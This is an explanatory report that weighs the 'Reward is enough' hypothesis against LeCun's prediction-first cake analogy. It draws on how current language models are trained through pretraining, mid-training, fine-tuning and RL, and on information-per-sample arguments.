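# "Reward Is Enough" and Pretraining-First Predictions About the Source of General Agency

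## The predictions and the way models came to be trained

Researchers in artificial intelligence disagree about the source of general agency, the ability to pursue many kinds of goals, over many steps, in many kinds of environment. One view is that it comes from reward. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), a paper by four researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, offers the general hypothesis that an agent maximising a single reward in a rich enough world would come to perceive, plan and use language because success there requires it. The paper also conjectures that powerful learning agents would develop these abilities in practice. The other view is that general agency comes from prediction. Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Facebook, told a conference in 2016 that most of intelligence would come from learning to predict data, with learning from reward as a small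 final addition. The systems that now come closest to general agency are language models, programs that produce text one piece at a time, and their developers train each model with both methods. The history of that training is therefore evidence on both predictions, although it rarely separates the effects of the two methods.

### Agents, rewards and three kinds of learning

Silver and colleagues define an agent as a system that receives an observation at each moment and chooses an action based on everything it has observed and done so far. The environment is everything else, and it responds to each action with the next observation. Only the part that makes decisions counts as the agent, so a robot's arms and cameras belong to the environment. A reward is a single number that arrives with the observations and measures progress towards a goal. The agent's task is to maximize some total of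 these numbers, such as their sum over a fixed number of steps. One of the paper's examples is a kitchen robot whose reward measures cleanliness, perhaps as judged by a person who checks occasionally.

The same paper defines general intelligence as "the ability to flexibly achieve a variety of goals in different contexts". General agency is similar but also requires persistence over many steps. Even a strong chess program lacks it, because it has one goal in one environment. A system that answers any exam question but cannot carry out a task lacks it too. Planning a family holiday is a fair everyday test, because it takes dozens of searches and bookings, and the plan has to change if the ferry turns out not to run on Sundays.

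Self-supervised learning, supervised learning and reinforcement learning (RL) differ in what corrects the learner. In self-supervised learning, the answers come from the data itself. A reader learns this way by covering the next word of a novel, guessing it and then uncovering it. Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019) describes the machine version, in which the system hides part of its input and predicts it from the rest. In supervised learning, someone has attached the right answer to each example, as when a parent holds up a picture card and says "giraffe". In RL, the learner acts, receives a reward and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it, without ever being given the right answer. Someone teaching themselves pinball learns this way from the score, which doesn't show which flick of the flipper mattered.

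The examples also come from different sources. The novel and the picture cards exist before learning begins, but in RL, as *Controllable AI* (2026) points out, the model trains on its own outputs, so what it can learn from depends on what it already does.

### The training stages of a current model

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and every stage of training changes the same numbers. The stages differ in what developers show the model and in the signal that determines each change. One of the best documented recent examples is a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes their training from start to finish. The largest model has about 375 billion parameters.

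Pretraining comes first. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token given the ones before it. Training then adjusts the parameters so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, write the quantity that training pushes up as a product over all positions in a text:

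$$P_\theta(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ is the parameters. The largest K2-Horizon model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and text in many languages. Other developers work on a similar scale with different mixtures. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports training on 30 trillion tokens, more than half of them code, with no text written by other language models. The K2 Team, by contrast, made about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for its corpus.

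This stage produces a base model, which has most of the knowledge and nearly all of the fluency of the finished system. But the model continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer, as a document might. According to Microsoft AI, pretraining and the stage after it leave open how the model should behave, how it should solve long tasks and how much computation it should spend on an answer.

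Mid-training keeps the objective of predicting the next token and changes the data. The K2 Team used about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data, and raised the amount of text the model can take in at once from 32,000 tokens to 512,000. The data is weighted towards long documents, reasoning and code, and includes records of agents at work. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) gives a full recipe from the chipmaker NVIDIA. About 41% of the mixture is proposed changes to software projects, with the surrounding code and any linked problem reports and discussion. Whole code repositories make up 20%, repeated pretraining data another 20%, and records of AI agents using tools 10%. Mid-training on 500 billion tokens of this mixture raised one model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real faults in software, from 60.7%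 to 64.5%, with the same later training in both cases.

The agent records make it harder to separate prediction from reward. Singhal and colleagues train the model to predict only what the agent wrote and did, and mask what the computer returned. The model still learns by prediction, but it predicts goal-directed actions, and some of the records come from earlier models. Microsoft AI, by contrast, drew its mid-training data entirely from its pretraining corpus, so its model had not been trained on any reasoning traces (written-out chains of thought) before RL began.

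In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model requests paired with good responses, and the model learns to produce the responses. The calculation is again next-token prediction. The most visible change is in the form of the output. The model answers the question, follows the instruction, or calls a tool in the format that the surrounding software requires. *Controllable AI* holds that this stage draws out and formats abilities more than it adds them, which is a judgement about the stage's results rather than part of its definition. The volume of data can still be large. The K2 Team used 330 billion tokens for its flagship model, about 2% of the pretraining total.

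RL then gives the model a score instead of an example to copy. To treat a language model as an agent, Srivastava and Aggarwal define the situation as the prompt and the text so far, the action as the choice of the next token, and the whole response as a sequence of actions. One complete attempt at a task is called a rollout.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate responses, developers train a reward model to predict those preferences, and the reward model then scores the language model's rollouts. Microsoft AI has annotators rate several responses to the same prompt from 1 to 5, and uses the probability that a response deserves a 5 as the reward. RLHF suits requests such as "explain opportunity cost", which have better and worse answers but no single correct one. It mostly changes how helpful, careful and pleasant the responses are.

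Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores a model's answer by checking the outcome. In *Lecture 5* of a course on training after pretraining, Nathan Lambert gives the example of summing the primes below 20, where an answer of 77 earns a reward of 1. For code, the check is whether the program passes its tests. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) argues for using such checks where possible because reward models make errors that can swamp the signal.

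Microsoft AI's version shows how a score turns into a change in the model. The model makes a group of attempts at one problem, and each attempt $i$ receives a reward $R_i$. Training then uses the attempt's advantage, its distance from the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If one of four attempts is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The right attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training makes the tokens in the right attempt more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If all four fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Microsoft AI makes up to 128 attempts per problem and discards problems that the model solves less than 10% or more than 80% of the time. The problems a model can learn from therefore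 depend on its starting ability.

The same procedure extends to long tasks. In Microsoft AI's software environments, the model works inside a copy of a real project, where it reads files, edits them and runs commands. The result of each action is added to the text the model uses to choose the next one. At the end, a program runs tests the model has not seen, and the reward depends on whether the tests for the bug now pass and the old tests still pass. After RLVR, a model typically writes long chains of thought before it answers, and it becomes better at finishing such tasks. However, developers seldom keep the two kinds of reward separate, and Lambert calls the clean distinction a teaching device.

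NVIDIA, the K2 Team and Microsoft AI all put large-scale prediction before RL, but the later stages have no fixed order. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) went through supervised fine-tuning, then RLVR, and then learned from more than ten specialist models. The K2 Team trained five specialists by RL directly after mid-training, averaged them into one model and did supervised fine-tuning last. Microsoft AI trained three specialists by RL, combined them through fine-tuning and finished with a light round of RL.

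### Timeline

- **2016.** LeCun presents the cake analogy at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The bulk of the cake is unsupervised learning (finding patterns in data without labels), supervised learning is the icing and RL is the cherry. In 2019, as Synced reported, LeCun changed "unsupervised" to "self-supervised".
- **2020.** OpenAI publishes GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Its predecessor GPT-2 had 1.5 billion.
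- **May 2021.** *Reward is enough* appears online in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*.
- **2022.** OpenAI applies RLHF to make its models follow instructions, first in InstructGPT and then, in November, in ChatGPT, which brings the method to the general public.
- **2024.** OpenAI previews o1 in September and releases it in full in December. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) credits it with showing that trained reasoning, and more computation at the time of answering, could raise scores in mathematics and coding.
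- **20 January 2025.** The Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1, a reasoning model whose weights anyone can download. A companion model, R1-Zero, goes from pretraining to RL with no supervised fine-tuning in between.
- **2026.** Agents become the main product. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6, Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5 all appear in July, and according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* their evaluations centre on long tasks with economic value, where earlier models had mostly faced fixed sets of questions.

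### Four ways to score a prediction

Both predictions predate almost everything on this list, and neither was a forecast of a particular training recipe. Comparing them with what happened is easier if four questions are kept separate: whether an ingredient is enough alone (sufficiency), whether developers could leave it out (necessity), which ingredient comes first (order), and how much of the training each one makes up (proportion).

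An ingredient can be a small part of the whole and still be necessary. Yeast is a percent or two of a loaf by weight. It can't make bread alone, but a baker who forgets it gets a flat loaf. Someone who predicted that yeast would be a minor ingredient would be right about its proportion but wrong to conclude that it was optional.

"Reward Is Enough" (2021) is mainly about sufficiency. Silver and colleagues leave open how to build the agent and decline to guarantee how much experience it would need, so their hypothesis implies little about order or proportion. The cake analogy is mainly about proportion. It also suggests an order, since a cherry goes on last, but it is ambiguous about whether RL is necessary, since a cake without a cherry is still a cake. Lambert separates proportion from order when he remarks that with agents RL "may be more than just the cherry in compute", while training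 still follows the cake's order. On that reading, a forecaster could be wrong about RL's share of compute but right about its place in the sequence.

Claims about order, sufficiency and necessity also need different kinds of evidence. Every leading developer pretrains first, which settles the order in practice but doesn't show that reward alone would have failed, because developers may simply have chosen the cheaper method. Showing that reward is sufficient requires a system that gained general agency from reward alone, while showing that an ingredient is necessary requires comparing training with and without it. If reward alone is enough for general agency, pretraining cannot be necessary for it, so showing that pretraining is necessary would count against the stronger readings of the 2021 paper.

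Proportion looks like the easiest to measure, but it requires choosing a unit. A stage's size can be measured in tokens, computing power, days of training or abilities gained, and these measures may not agree. A single long rollout may use a great deal of computation and end in one number, a 1 or a 0, while the same computation in pretraining would have corrected the model at every token.

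## The case that reward is enough

Silver and colleagues start from the way researchers had divided intelligence into separate abilities, each with its own objective. A vision system had to label objects correctly, a language system had to parse sentences or judge their sentiment, and game theorists treated social intelligence as finding the equilibrium of a game. Such an objective helps engineers build one ability, but it doesn't explain why an animal would have that ability or how to combine it with others. Silver and colleagues replace all these objectives with a single one, maximising reward. Their main example from nature is a squirrel that acts to reduce its hunger. It needs perception to tell good nuts from bad, planning to choose where to hide them, memory to find them again, and enough social intelligence to mislead thieves. These abilities are already integrated because they all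 serve the same goal.

### Three claims about reward

"Reward Is Enough" hypothesizes that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward by an agent", meaning that they serve as means to that end. The hypothesis covers any agent that is good at collecting reward, however it became good at it. The paper allows that the necessary algorithms may not exist yet.

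Silver and colleagues regard trial and error as the most general way to become good at collecting reward. Their learning conjecture is that powerful RL agents in complex environments "will in practice give rise to sophisticated expressions of intelligence". If so, they write, this is a complete pathway to artificial general intelligence. The hypothesis could hold even if the conjecture failed, because an ability could make sense as a way of maximizing reward even if an agent were unlikely to discover it by trial and error.

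Both claims differ from the reward hypothesis, an older idea from the textbook Sutton wrote with Andrew Barto. It holds that every goal can take the form of a reward. For the kitchen robot, it implies that a single number can capture what the owner means by a clean kitchen. The reward-is-enough hypothesis implies that a robot good at raising this number would have perception, memory and some command of language.

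Peter Vamplew, Cameron Foale and Richard Dazeley object to representing reward as a single number, both in a blog post, *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* (2022), and, with other researchers, in a journal reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*. The alternative is a vector reward, which keeps several objectives as separate numbers. Suppose the kitchen robot should clean quickly and never scald anyone. If its reward is a single number, the designer has to decide in advance how much cleanliness is worth a small risk of a scald. Separate numbers keep the trade-off visible, so the owner can change it later. Silver and colleagues had already noted that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives, but someone still has to choose the weights. The objection matters a good deal for safety but less for the source of general agency, since an agent with a vector reward still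 learns from reward.

### The pebble collector

The boldest example in "Reward Is Enough" (2021) is an agent that receives a reward of +1 each time it collects a round pebble. The reward is not defined in terms of language, tools or other people. To collect a few pebbles, the agent only has to recognise them and pick them up. To collect more, it has to find its way to pebble beaches, store what it has gathered and learn how the tides move pebbles. The paper's list continues with using vehicles, quarrying, shaping new pebbles, persuading people to help and, finally, building a corporation that collects pebbles. At each stage, the agent needs more abilities to earn more reward.

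On this account, the complexity comes from the world, so the choice of reward should matter little. A squirrel that maximised its survival time, or a robot that maximised praise from its owner, would still need much the same perception and movement. This robustness keeps the hypothesis from being trivial. A designer can induce almost any behaviour by rewarding it directly, for instance by giving a reward for each grammatical sentence, but Silver and colleagues say they mean something much stronger.

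The pebble example shows what the highest-scoring behaviour would involve, but not that an agent would find it by trial and error. An agent that shovels pebbles into a bucket is already doing well, and founding a company would bring it no pebbles for the first year. It would need some way to discover that the company would eventually bring in more. The conjecture depends on this discovery, though the hypothesis does not.

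In *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes a case in which a single reward gives a learner conflicting incentives. Someone designing a songbird's brain wants the bird to sing well and has already built in a mechanism that judges its song. The obvious rule is to give more reward for better singing. But the bird also decides how to divide its time between practising and foraging, and this rule makes practice least rewarding when the bird sings badly and most needs to practise. Separate signals for how to sing and whether to sing would avoid the conflict. Silver and colleagues leave room for this by allowing, in a footnote, an agent's internal reward to differ from the designer's goal as long as it serves that goal. Even so, evolution or an engineer then has to work out the internal rewards, and that could be a large part of the job.

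Herbert Roitblat, a data scientist, makes a more basic objection in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021). He calls the thesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and says its proponents repeat it instead of offering specific evidence. The criticism fits the hypothesis well, because if a good agent is defined as one that collects a lot of reward, and agents without language get no reward from the environment, then a good agent has language regardless of the facts about learning. Slides from a 2025 course at McGill University, where Precup teaches, present the paper as "a thought experiment" about whether reward could be one overarching formulation of the problem.

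In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) goes through nearly the same abilities as the 2021 paper, from perception to imitation, and argues that reward maximisation cannot explain them. He calls the attempt to explain them this way a "reductio ad lucrum", a reduction to profit. Glukhov therefore treats the hypothesis as false, whereas Roitblat thinks it is too loose to be false. Roitblat seems closer to right about the hypothesis alone, but its proponents commit themselves to much more with the conjecture and the arguments against rival methods.

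### AlphaZero as evidence

Silver and colleagues' main evidence is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. Earlier research on Go had treated openings, shape, tactics and endgames as separate problems with separate methods, and had struggled to combine them. AlphaZero has one reward, which is 0 until the final move and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It learned by playing against itself, without the human games that DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo had studied (MIT Technology Review, *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own*, 2019).

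AlphaZero learned the separate skills of Go and how to combine them. It discovered new opening sequences, used surprising shapes that made sense in the context of the whole board, and played safe when it was ahead. In chess, the same method produced different abilities, such as using the mobility of the pieces well. So in these games, a signal of only wins and losses was enough to produce many skills that nobody had specified.

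The games are also unusually easy to learn from. The rules are exact and known in advance, the program can easily play millions of games, and the winner is always clear. AlphaZero learned each game in a separate training run, so no single agent could play them all. Silver and colleagues also cite agents that learned Atari video games and robots that learned to grip objects, but they concede that all these settings are "far narrower in scope" than those that animals face. Applying the results from Go to the natural world is an extrapolation, and AlphaZero's success can't show how far it holds.

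### Why prediction and imitation would fall short

Prediction is the most important alternative to reward for this report. "Reward Is Enough" argues that prediction cannot "in isolation" be enough for intelligence that pursues goals, because it offers no principle for choosing actions. For example, a perfect tide forecast shows when a beach will be clear, but not whether to go there. The paper makes a similar point against the theory that brains work to minimise surprise, which provides no way to direct an agent towards arbitrary goals.

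This argument works less well when the system predicts human behaviour. A system that predicts what a competent person would do next can choose actions by doing whatever it predicts. Silver and colleagues discuss this case under supervised learning. They accept that one might imagine all human abilities emerging from enough human data, but they object that the system would be limited to behaviour people already show, so it would not discover creative solutions or serve non-human goals in non-human environments.

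"Reward Is Enough" extends the objection to offline learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed collection of data without acting. Such data "may only be enough" for problems that it already largely solves. For example, a large record of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. An agent that acts can look for what it doesn't know, test its beliefs and correct the errors that currently matter most, while a fixed record will rarely contain the agent's exact situation. The squirrel example is an easy case for the argument, however, because squirrels don't build machines. Web-scale text includes engineering manuals and patents, so it is much less clear whether that text already largely solves the problem of building a nut harvester.

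"Reward Is Enough" cites the GPT-3 paper among the successes of treating language as prediction, but says that language modelling "may not be sufficient" for the full range of linguistic ability. For example, two people carrying an awkward object talk about what they both see and feel, a salesperson chooses words for their effect on the customer, and new circumstances, such as an unfamiliar disease, may call for uses of language that no existing text contains. This claim is more cautious than the paper's claim about prediction in general, which uses the word "cannot".

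### How much a reward can teach

A win or a loss at the end of a long game is very little information for a learner to work with. LeCun's case for prediction rests largely on this point. Silver and colleagues reply that an agent can get more out of its experience than the reward itself. Many RL methods learn a value function, an estimate of how much reward is still to come from each situation. In the standard method, which Sutton published in 1988, the agent corrects each estimate using the next one:

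$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\left[r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\right]$$

Here $V(s_t)$ is the estimated value of the situation at time $t$, $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows, $\alpha$ sets how far each correction moves the estimate, and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. Suppose a program estimates its chance of winning at 0.5, and one move later at 0.7. No reward has arrived, but with $\alpha$ at 0.1 and $\gamma$ at 1, the earlier estimate rises to 0.52. The program learns at every move, and the final result gradually changes the estimates for the positions that led to it.

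An agent can also learn to predict what it will observe and use the predictions to plan, and it can learn by watching other agents. These are sensible answers, but they bring the two camps closer together. LeCun wanted most learning to consist of predicting observations, and Silver and colleagues accept such prediction as a means of maximizing reward. The two camps still disagree about which objective is primary and how much each one contributes.

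"Reward Is Enough" offers no "theoretical guarantee on the sample efficiency" of RL agents, meaning how much experience they need, and adds that someone could construct artificial environments in which learning fails. Researchers often simplify the problem to make learning faster, but Silver and colleagues prefer to face its full difficulty because they think any broadly capable agent would have to face it anyway. This is a reasonable research strategy, but the lack of any claim about speed weakens the conjecture as a forecast, since even an agent that needed a million years of practice would be consistent with it.

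### Whether pretraining counts as support

A defender of *Reward Is Enough* (2021) could cite several passages to claim today's language models as a success for its view. The paper allows for innate knowledge. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it could learn about lions, and an artificial agent may likewise have knowledge "by design". Pretraining could be a way to provide such knowledge. The paper also allows an agent to learn from predictions as well as rewards. A footnote in Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) extends the hypothesis to environments that contain people and to rewards based on human feedback, which includes RLHF.

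The rest of the 2021 paper fits this reading badly. Silver and colleagues remark that useful prior knowledge is difficult to construct, and they expect learned knowledge to matter more as environments become richer. Pretraining turned out to provide such prior knowledge in enormous quantities, and developers rely on it for their most general agents. The additional signals in the paper come from the agent's own experience, whereas pretraining text comes from other people's experience. Silver and colleagues also discuss language modelling and offline data as alternatives to learning from reward, never as preparation for it.

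The gazelle comparison is also weak because evolution maximises reproductive success in the 2021 framework, so even instinct comes from a kind of reward, whereas a base model's knowledge comes from predicting text. Treating each correct prediction as a rewarded action, as a defender might, amounts to rewarding an ability directly, which is the trivial version of the hypothesis that Silver and colleagues set aside.

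Counting pretraining as support would also make the claim nearly impossible to refute. It would be supported if RL succeeded without pretraining, and also if RL succeeded only with pretraining, since pretraining would count as innate knowledge. The hypothesis is compatible with either result because it doesn't specify where abilities come from. The conjecture is easier to refute because it attributes them to learning from reward. The success of RL after pretraining supports the weaker claim that reward can improve and direct an agent that already knows a great deal.

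### Claims that later events can test

| Claim in the 2021 paper | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Powerful RL agents in rich environments will become generally intelligent | Large, sustained attempts without pretraining that produce only narrow agents |
| Many different rewards lead to similar abilities | Agents whose breadth depends on a carefully designed reward or set of tasks |
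| Prediction alone is not enough for intelligence that pursues goals | A base model that pursues varied goals over many steps without further training |
| Imitation and offline data stay close to solutions that the data contains | Original solutions to hard problems from a model trained only on human data |
| Language modelling may not be enough for purposeful, situated language | A model trained only on text that uses language well to get things done in new situations |
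| Useful prior knowledge is hard to construct, and matters less in richer environments | Cheap, broad prior knowledge that the most general agents depend on |

The conjecture in the first row is the hardest to refute, because a defender can always reply that the agent was not powerful enough or the environment not rich enough. The claims about rivals are easier to refute, because a single clear counterexample would do it.

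### From sufficiency to experience

By 2025, two of the four researchers, Silver and Sutton, had changed their emphasis. They divide the recent history of AI into an era of simulation, an era of human data and a coming era of experience. In the era of simulation, RL agents mastered Go, poker, StarCraft II and many other tasks that had a simulator and a clear reward. But these agents "did not leap the gap" to open-ended real-world problems, where rewards are many and seem ill-defined. Large language models reached a "sweeping level of generality" by learning from human data instead. In 2021, AlphaZero was the best evidence that the same principle would extend to richer worlds, but in 2025 Silver, its lead researcher, conceded that this had not yet happened. He and Sutton give the reward-is-enough thesis only a sentence and a footnote, introduced with "There is an argument that".

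They argue that high-quality human data is running out, and that imitation can't produce theorems or technologies that nobody has thought of. They also argue that the field gave up agents' ability to discover knowledge for themselves when it moved to human data. They expect the new era to combine this ability with the generality of language models. Agents would learn over months or years instead of within one short conversation, and would act through computers and scientific instruments.

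Their rewards would be "grounded", meaning they measure what happened in the world. In RLHF, a person judges a response before anyone has acted on it. For a cake recipe, a grounded reward would come from someone who had eaten the cake, rather than an expert who had only read the recipe. Silver and Sutton argue that judging in advance limits performance, because an agent can't discover strategies that its judges fail to appreciate. To keep such agents under control, they suggest a neural network that turns the user's goal into a reward. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, and change their weights if the user is dissatisfied. This partly answers Vamplew and colleagues, since the weights can change, but the output is still one number.

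Their leading example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more through RL. It also started from a pretrained language model, according to DeepMind's 2024 announcement. AlphaProof is therefore good evidence that experience can come to outweigh human data, but it offers little support for the idea that an agent can do without human data.

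The 2025 paper's main forecast is that experience will "ultimately dwarf the scale of human data". Of the four questions, Silver and Sutton had moved from the one about sufficiency to the one about proportion. They also complain that RLHF bypassed much of classical RL, including value functions, exploration and learned models of the world. *The Era of Experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply on the Alignment Forum, notes that they envisage a far more central role for RL than it has in reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3. Heavier RL on current language models would therefore fulfil the forecast only in part.

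### Oak Lab and Ineffable Intelligence

Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on RL, has become one of the best-known critics of language models. In its report on his May 2026 lecture at MIT, the student newspaper The Tech (2026) noted his view that large-scale pretraining and language models are a "dead end" for superintelligence. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, he argued in June that generative AI imitates well but cannot evaluate its own outputs and so cannot make real discoveries. That criticism may be fair to a system trained only to imitate, but it is hard to maintain against models trained with heavy RL, which have since proved new theorems.

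Sutton's objection to pretraining is narrower than the phrase "dead end" suggests. In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 podcast episode from the venture capital firm Sequoia, he called language models "an amazing scientific breakthrough" and estimated that fluent language is 20% or a quarter of intelligence. He said there is nothing wrong with prior knowledge and that it should help learning. Khurram Javed, his former student and now his business partner, said, "We can do as much pre-training as we want." They object that a model stops learning when it goes into use, because its parameters no longer change. They believe that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, so no knowledge prepared in advance can be adequate for long.

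When the interviewer pointed out that models do learn from the text in front of them, Sutton replied that "their weights never change". A year earlier, Silver and Sutton had defined RL more broadly, as adapting to experience by any means, including by adapting to the text in front of a model. By that definition, an agent that reads an error message and tries something else is already learning from experience in a small way.

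Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company, in 2026 to found Oak Lab in Toronto, named after a design Sutton presented at NeurIPS in 2025. The abstract, *The Oak Architecture*, describes an agent that keeps creating its own abstractions and whose components all learn continually. Each parameter also has its own learned step size, which controls how fast it changes. Most parameters would change very slowly, to keep new learning from overwriting old, a failure called catastrophic forgetting. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way* reports that the agent begins with no specific knowledge of its world. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* describes the venture as in its earliest stages, with the long-term goal of a trillion-parameter agent that learns and plans on 20 watts. Sutton calls current deep learning "weak and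 inefficient" and in need of "fundamentally new ideas". If he is right, present methods may be too weak to test the learning conjecture fairly.

Silver has chosen the more direct test. He left DeepMind and became a director of the London company Ineffable Intelligence in January 2026. In April the company raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation, the largest seed round ever in Europe (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, Fortune). In June, Adshead (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* that Ineffable had chosen Google's cloud service and Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips for training. Four of the six people who joined as "cofounders" in September had worked with Silver at DeepMind. One of them, Junhyuk Oh, led RL on AlphaStar, the StarCraft program, and will run RL at the new company.

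Ineffable aims to build a "superlearner" that discovers all its knowledge through its own experience, from basic movement to scientific breakthroughs, without pretraining or human data. This description comes from *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, who co-led Sequoia's investment and so have an interest in the company's success. Their main precedent is AlphaGo Zero, the immediate forerunner of AlphaZero. They say that removing human games from training raised its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, from about 3,700 to over 5,000. AlphaGo Zero also had a new network design, so only part of that gain came from removing the human games. Go also has set rules that determine the winner, while Ineffable has to build a world rich enough that an agent starting without language or science would need to develop both. News reports up to September 2026 describe the company's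 funding, hiring and computing power, but no results.

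## LeCun's case for putting prediction first

LeCun's cake analogy quantifies how little an agent can learn from an occasional reward. *A Path to AI*, LeCun's slides from around the time of the 2016 talk, gives the size of each part of the cake in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

LeCun's cake analogy compares three kinds of learning by how much information each sample provides. Pure RL is the cherry, where the machine predicts a reward that arrives once in a while, which provides "a few bits for some samples". Supervised learning is the icing, where the machine predicts a category or a few numbers, which provides 10 to 10,000 bits per sample. Unsupervised or predictive learning is the génoise, the sponge that makes up most of the cake. Here the machine predicts any part of its input from any other part, such as the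 next frames of a video, which provides millions of bits per sample. *Energy-Based Approaches To Representation Learning* (LeCun, 2019) repeats these figures but uses the newer name, self-supervised learning.

### The argument from information

LeCun starts from the premise that the more a machine has to predict, the larger it can usefully be. The training data has to supply enough information to set a large network's many parameters. If each example supplies only a few bits, the network needs an enormous number of examples.

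LeCun quotes a 2014 Reddit comment by Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, who noted that the brain has about $10^{14}$ synapses but a person lives for only about $10^9$ seconds. The brain therefore has about 100,000 synapses to set for every second of life, and nobody receives that many rewards or labels a second. Hinton concluded that the brain must do a lot of unsupervised learning, because only the senses could supply that much information.

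Hinton's figure assumes that experience has to set each synapse separately. If genes fix some synapses, or if many could take almost any value without affecting behaviour, the brain would need less information than that. But the gap is so wide that even after a fairly large correction, rewards would still supply far too little information.

Silver and colleagues later answered that a value function lets an agent learn at every step, even when no reward arrives. LeCun had already said in his slides that predicting a value function was "not enough". Predicting a value function gives the learner one number at a time, while predicting a video frame gives it a whole image.

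By 2019, LeCun could also point to how much practice RL needed. An agent needed the equivalent of 83 hours of play to reach a level on Atari games that people reach in 15 minutes. AlphaStar used 200 years of StarCraft play, and OpenAI's robot hand used 10,000 years of simulation to learn to handle a Rubik's cube. Simulators can run faster than real time on many machines at once, but the real world can't be sped up, and mistakes there can be fatal. LeCun did not dismiss RL altogether, and a slide headed "Not a jab at RL" listed his own laboratory's work on it, including a win in a 2016 competition to play the video game Doom. He objected that RL without a model of the world worked in games but not outside them.

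### Counting bits in a language model

Language models are a convenient test of the argument because prediction and reward train the same parameters on the same kind of material. If a model gave the true next token a probability of $p$, seeing that token provides $-\log_2 p$ bits of information. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who writes about AI, illustrates *bits per sample* with the words "The sky is". An untrained model might give "blue" a probability of 0.001%. In pretraining, it sees the right answer, which provides about 16.6 bits. In RL, it would keep guessing, perhaps 100,000 times, before it got the word right.

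A reward for passing or failing provides an average of

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, where $p$ is now the chance of passing. This can't exceed 1 bit, which it reaches when the model passes half the time. A model that almost always fails learns little from one more failure. For the untrained model guessing "blue", each guess is worth about 0.00018 bits.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates how much information each token of pretraining provides. The upper limit is about 16 bits, because a model chooses among roughly 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. The figure falls to about 3 bits for most of the training, because most tokens are fairly predictable once the model can use the context. The table applies these estimates to 10,000 tokens of text and to one rollout of the same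 length.

| What the model trains on | Bits from 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Text, at the start of pretraining | up to 160,000 |
| Text, for most of pretraining | about 30,000 |
| One rollout, if the model passes 50% of the time | 1 |
| One rollout, if it passes 10% of the time | 0.47 |
| One rollout, if it passes 1% of the time | 0.08 |

Even at the best pass rate, the text provides about 30,000 times as much information as the rollout. The gap grows with the length of the task. Ord guesses that an agent might produce a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour or two, and would still receive at most one bit at the end.

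A cruder version of the argument is based on how often the model gets feedback, rather than how many bits the feedback contains. Pretraining corrects the model at every token. If a typical RL rollout is 1,000 tokens long and earns one reward, RL would have to make up 99.9% of all training tokens for the model to receive as many rewards as corrections.

These figures support LeCun's ranking but not the sizes he gave. A single token provides about as many bits as a small supervised sample, and only a long document reaches tens of thousands of bits. His figure of millions of bits for prediction was for video. Measuring bits per sample is also inconsistent, since a sample can be a word, a frame or a day-long rollout. Comparing bits per token, or per unit of computation, would be fairer.

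### What the bits leave out

The count is an upper limit on the information that a training signal provides. A model may absorb much less, so Ord warns that the argument may be weaker than it seems. As a rough check, he estimates that GPT-4 has about $10^{12}$ parameters and trained on about $10^{13}$ tokens, which gives about 3 bits of storage per token. This matches the 3 bits that each token provides, so the model could plausibly have retained a good part of that information.

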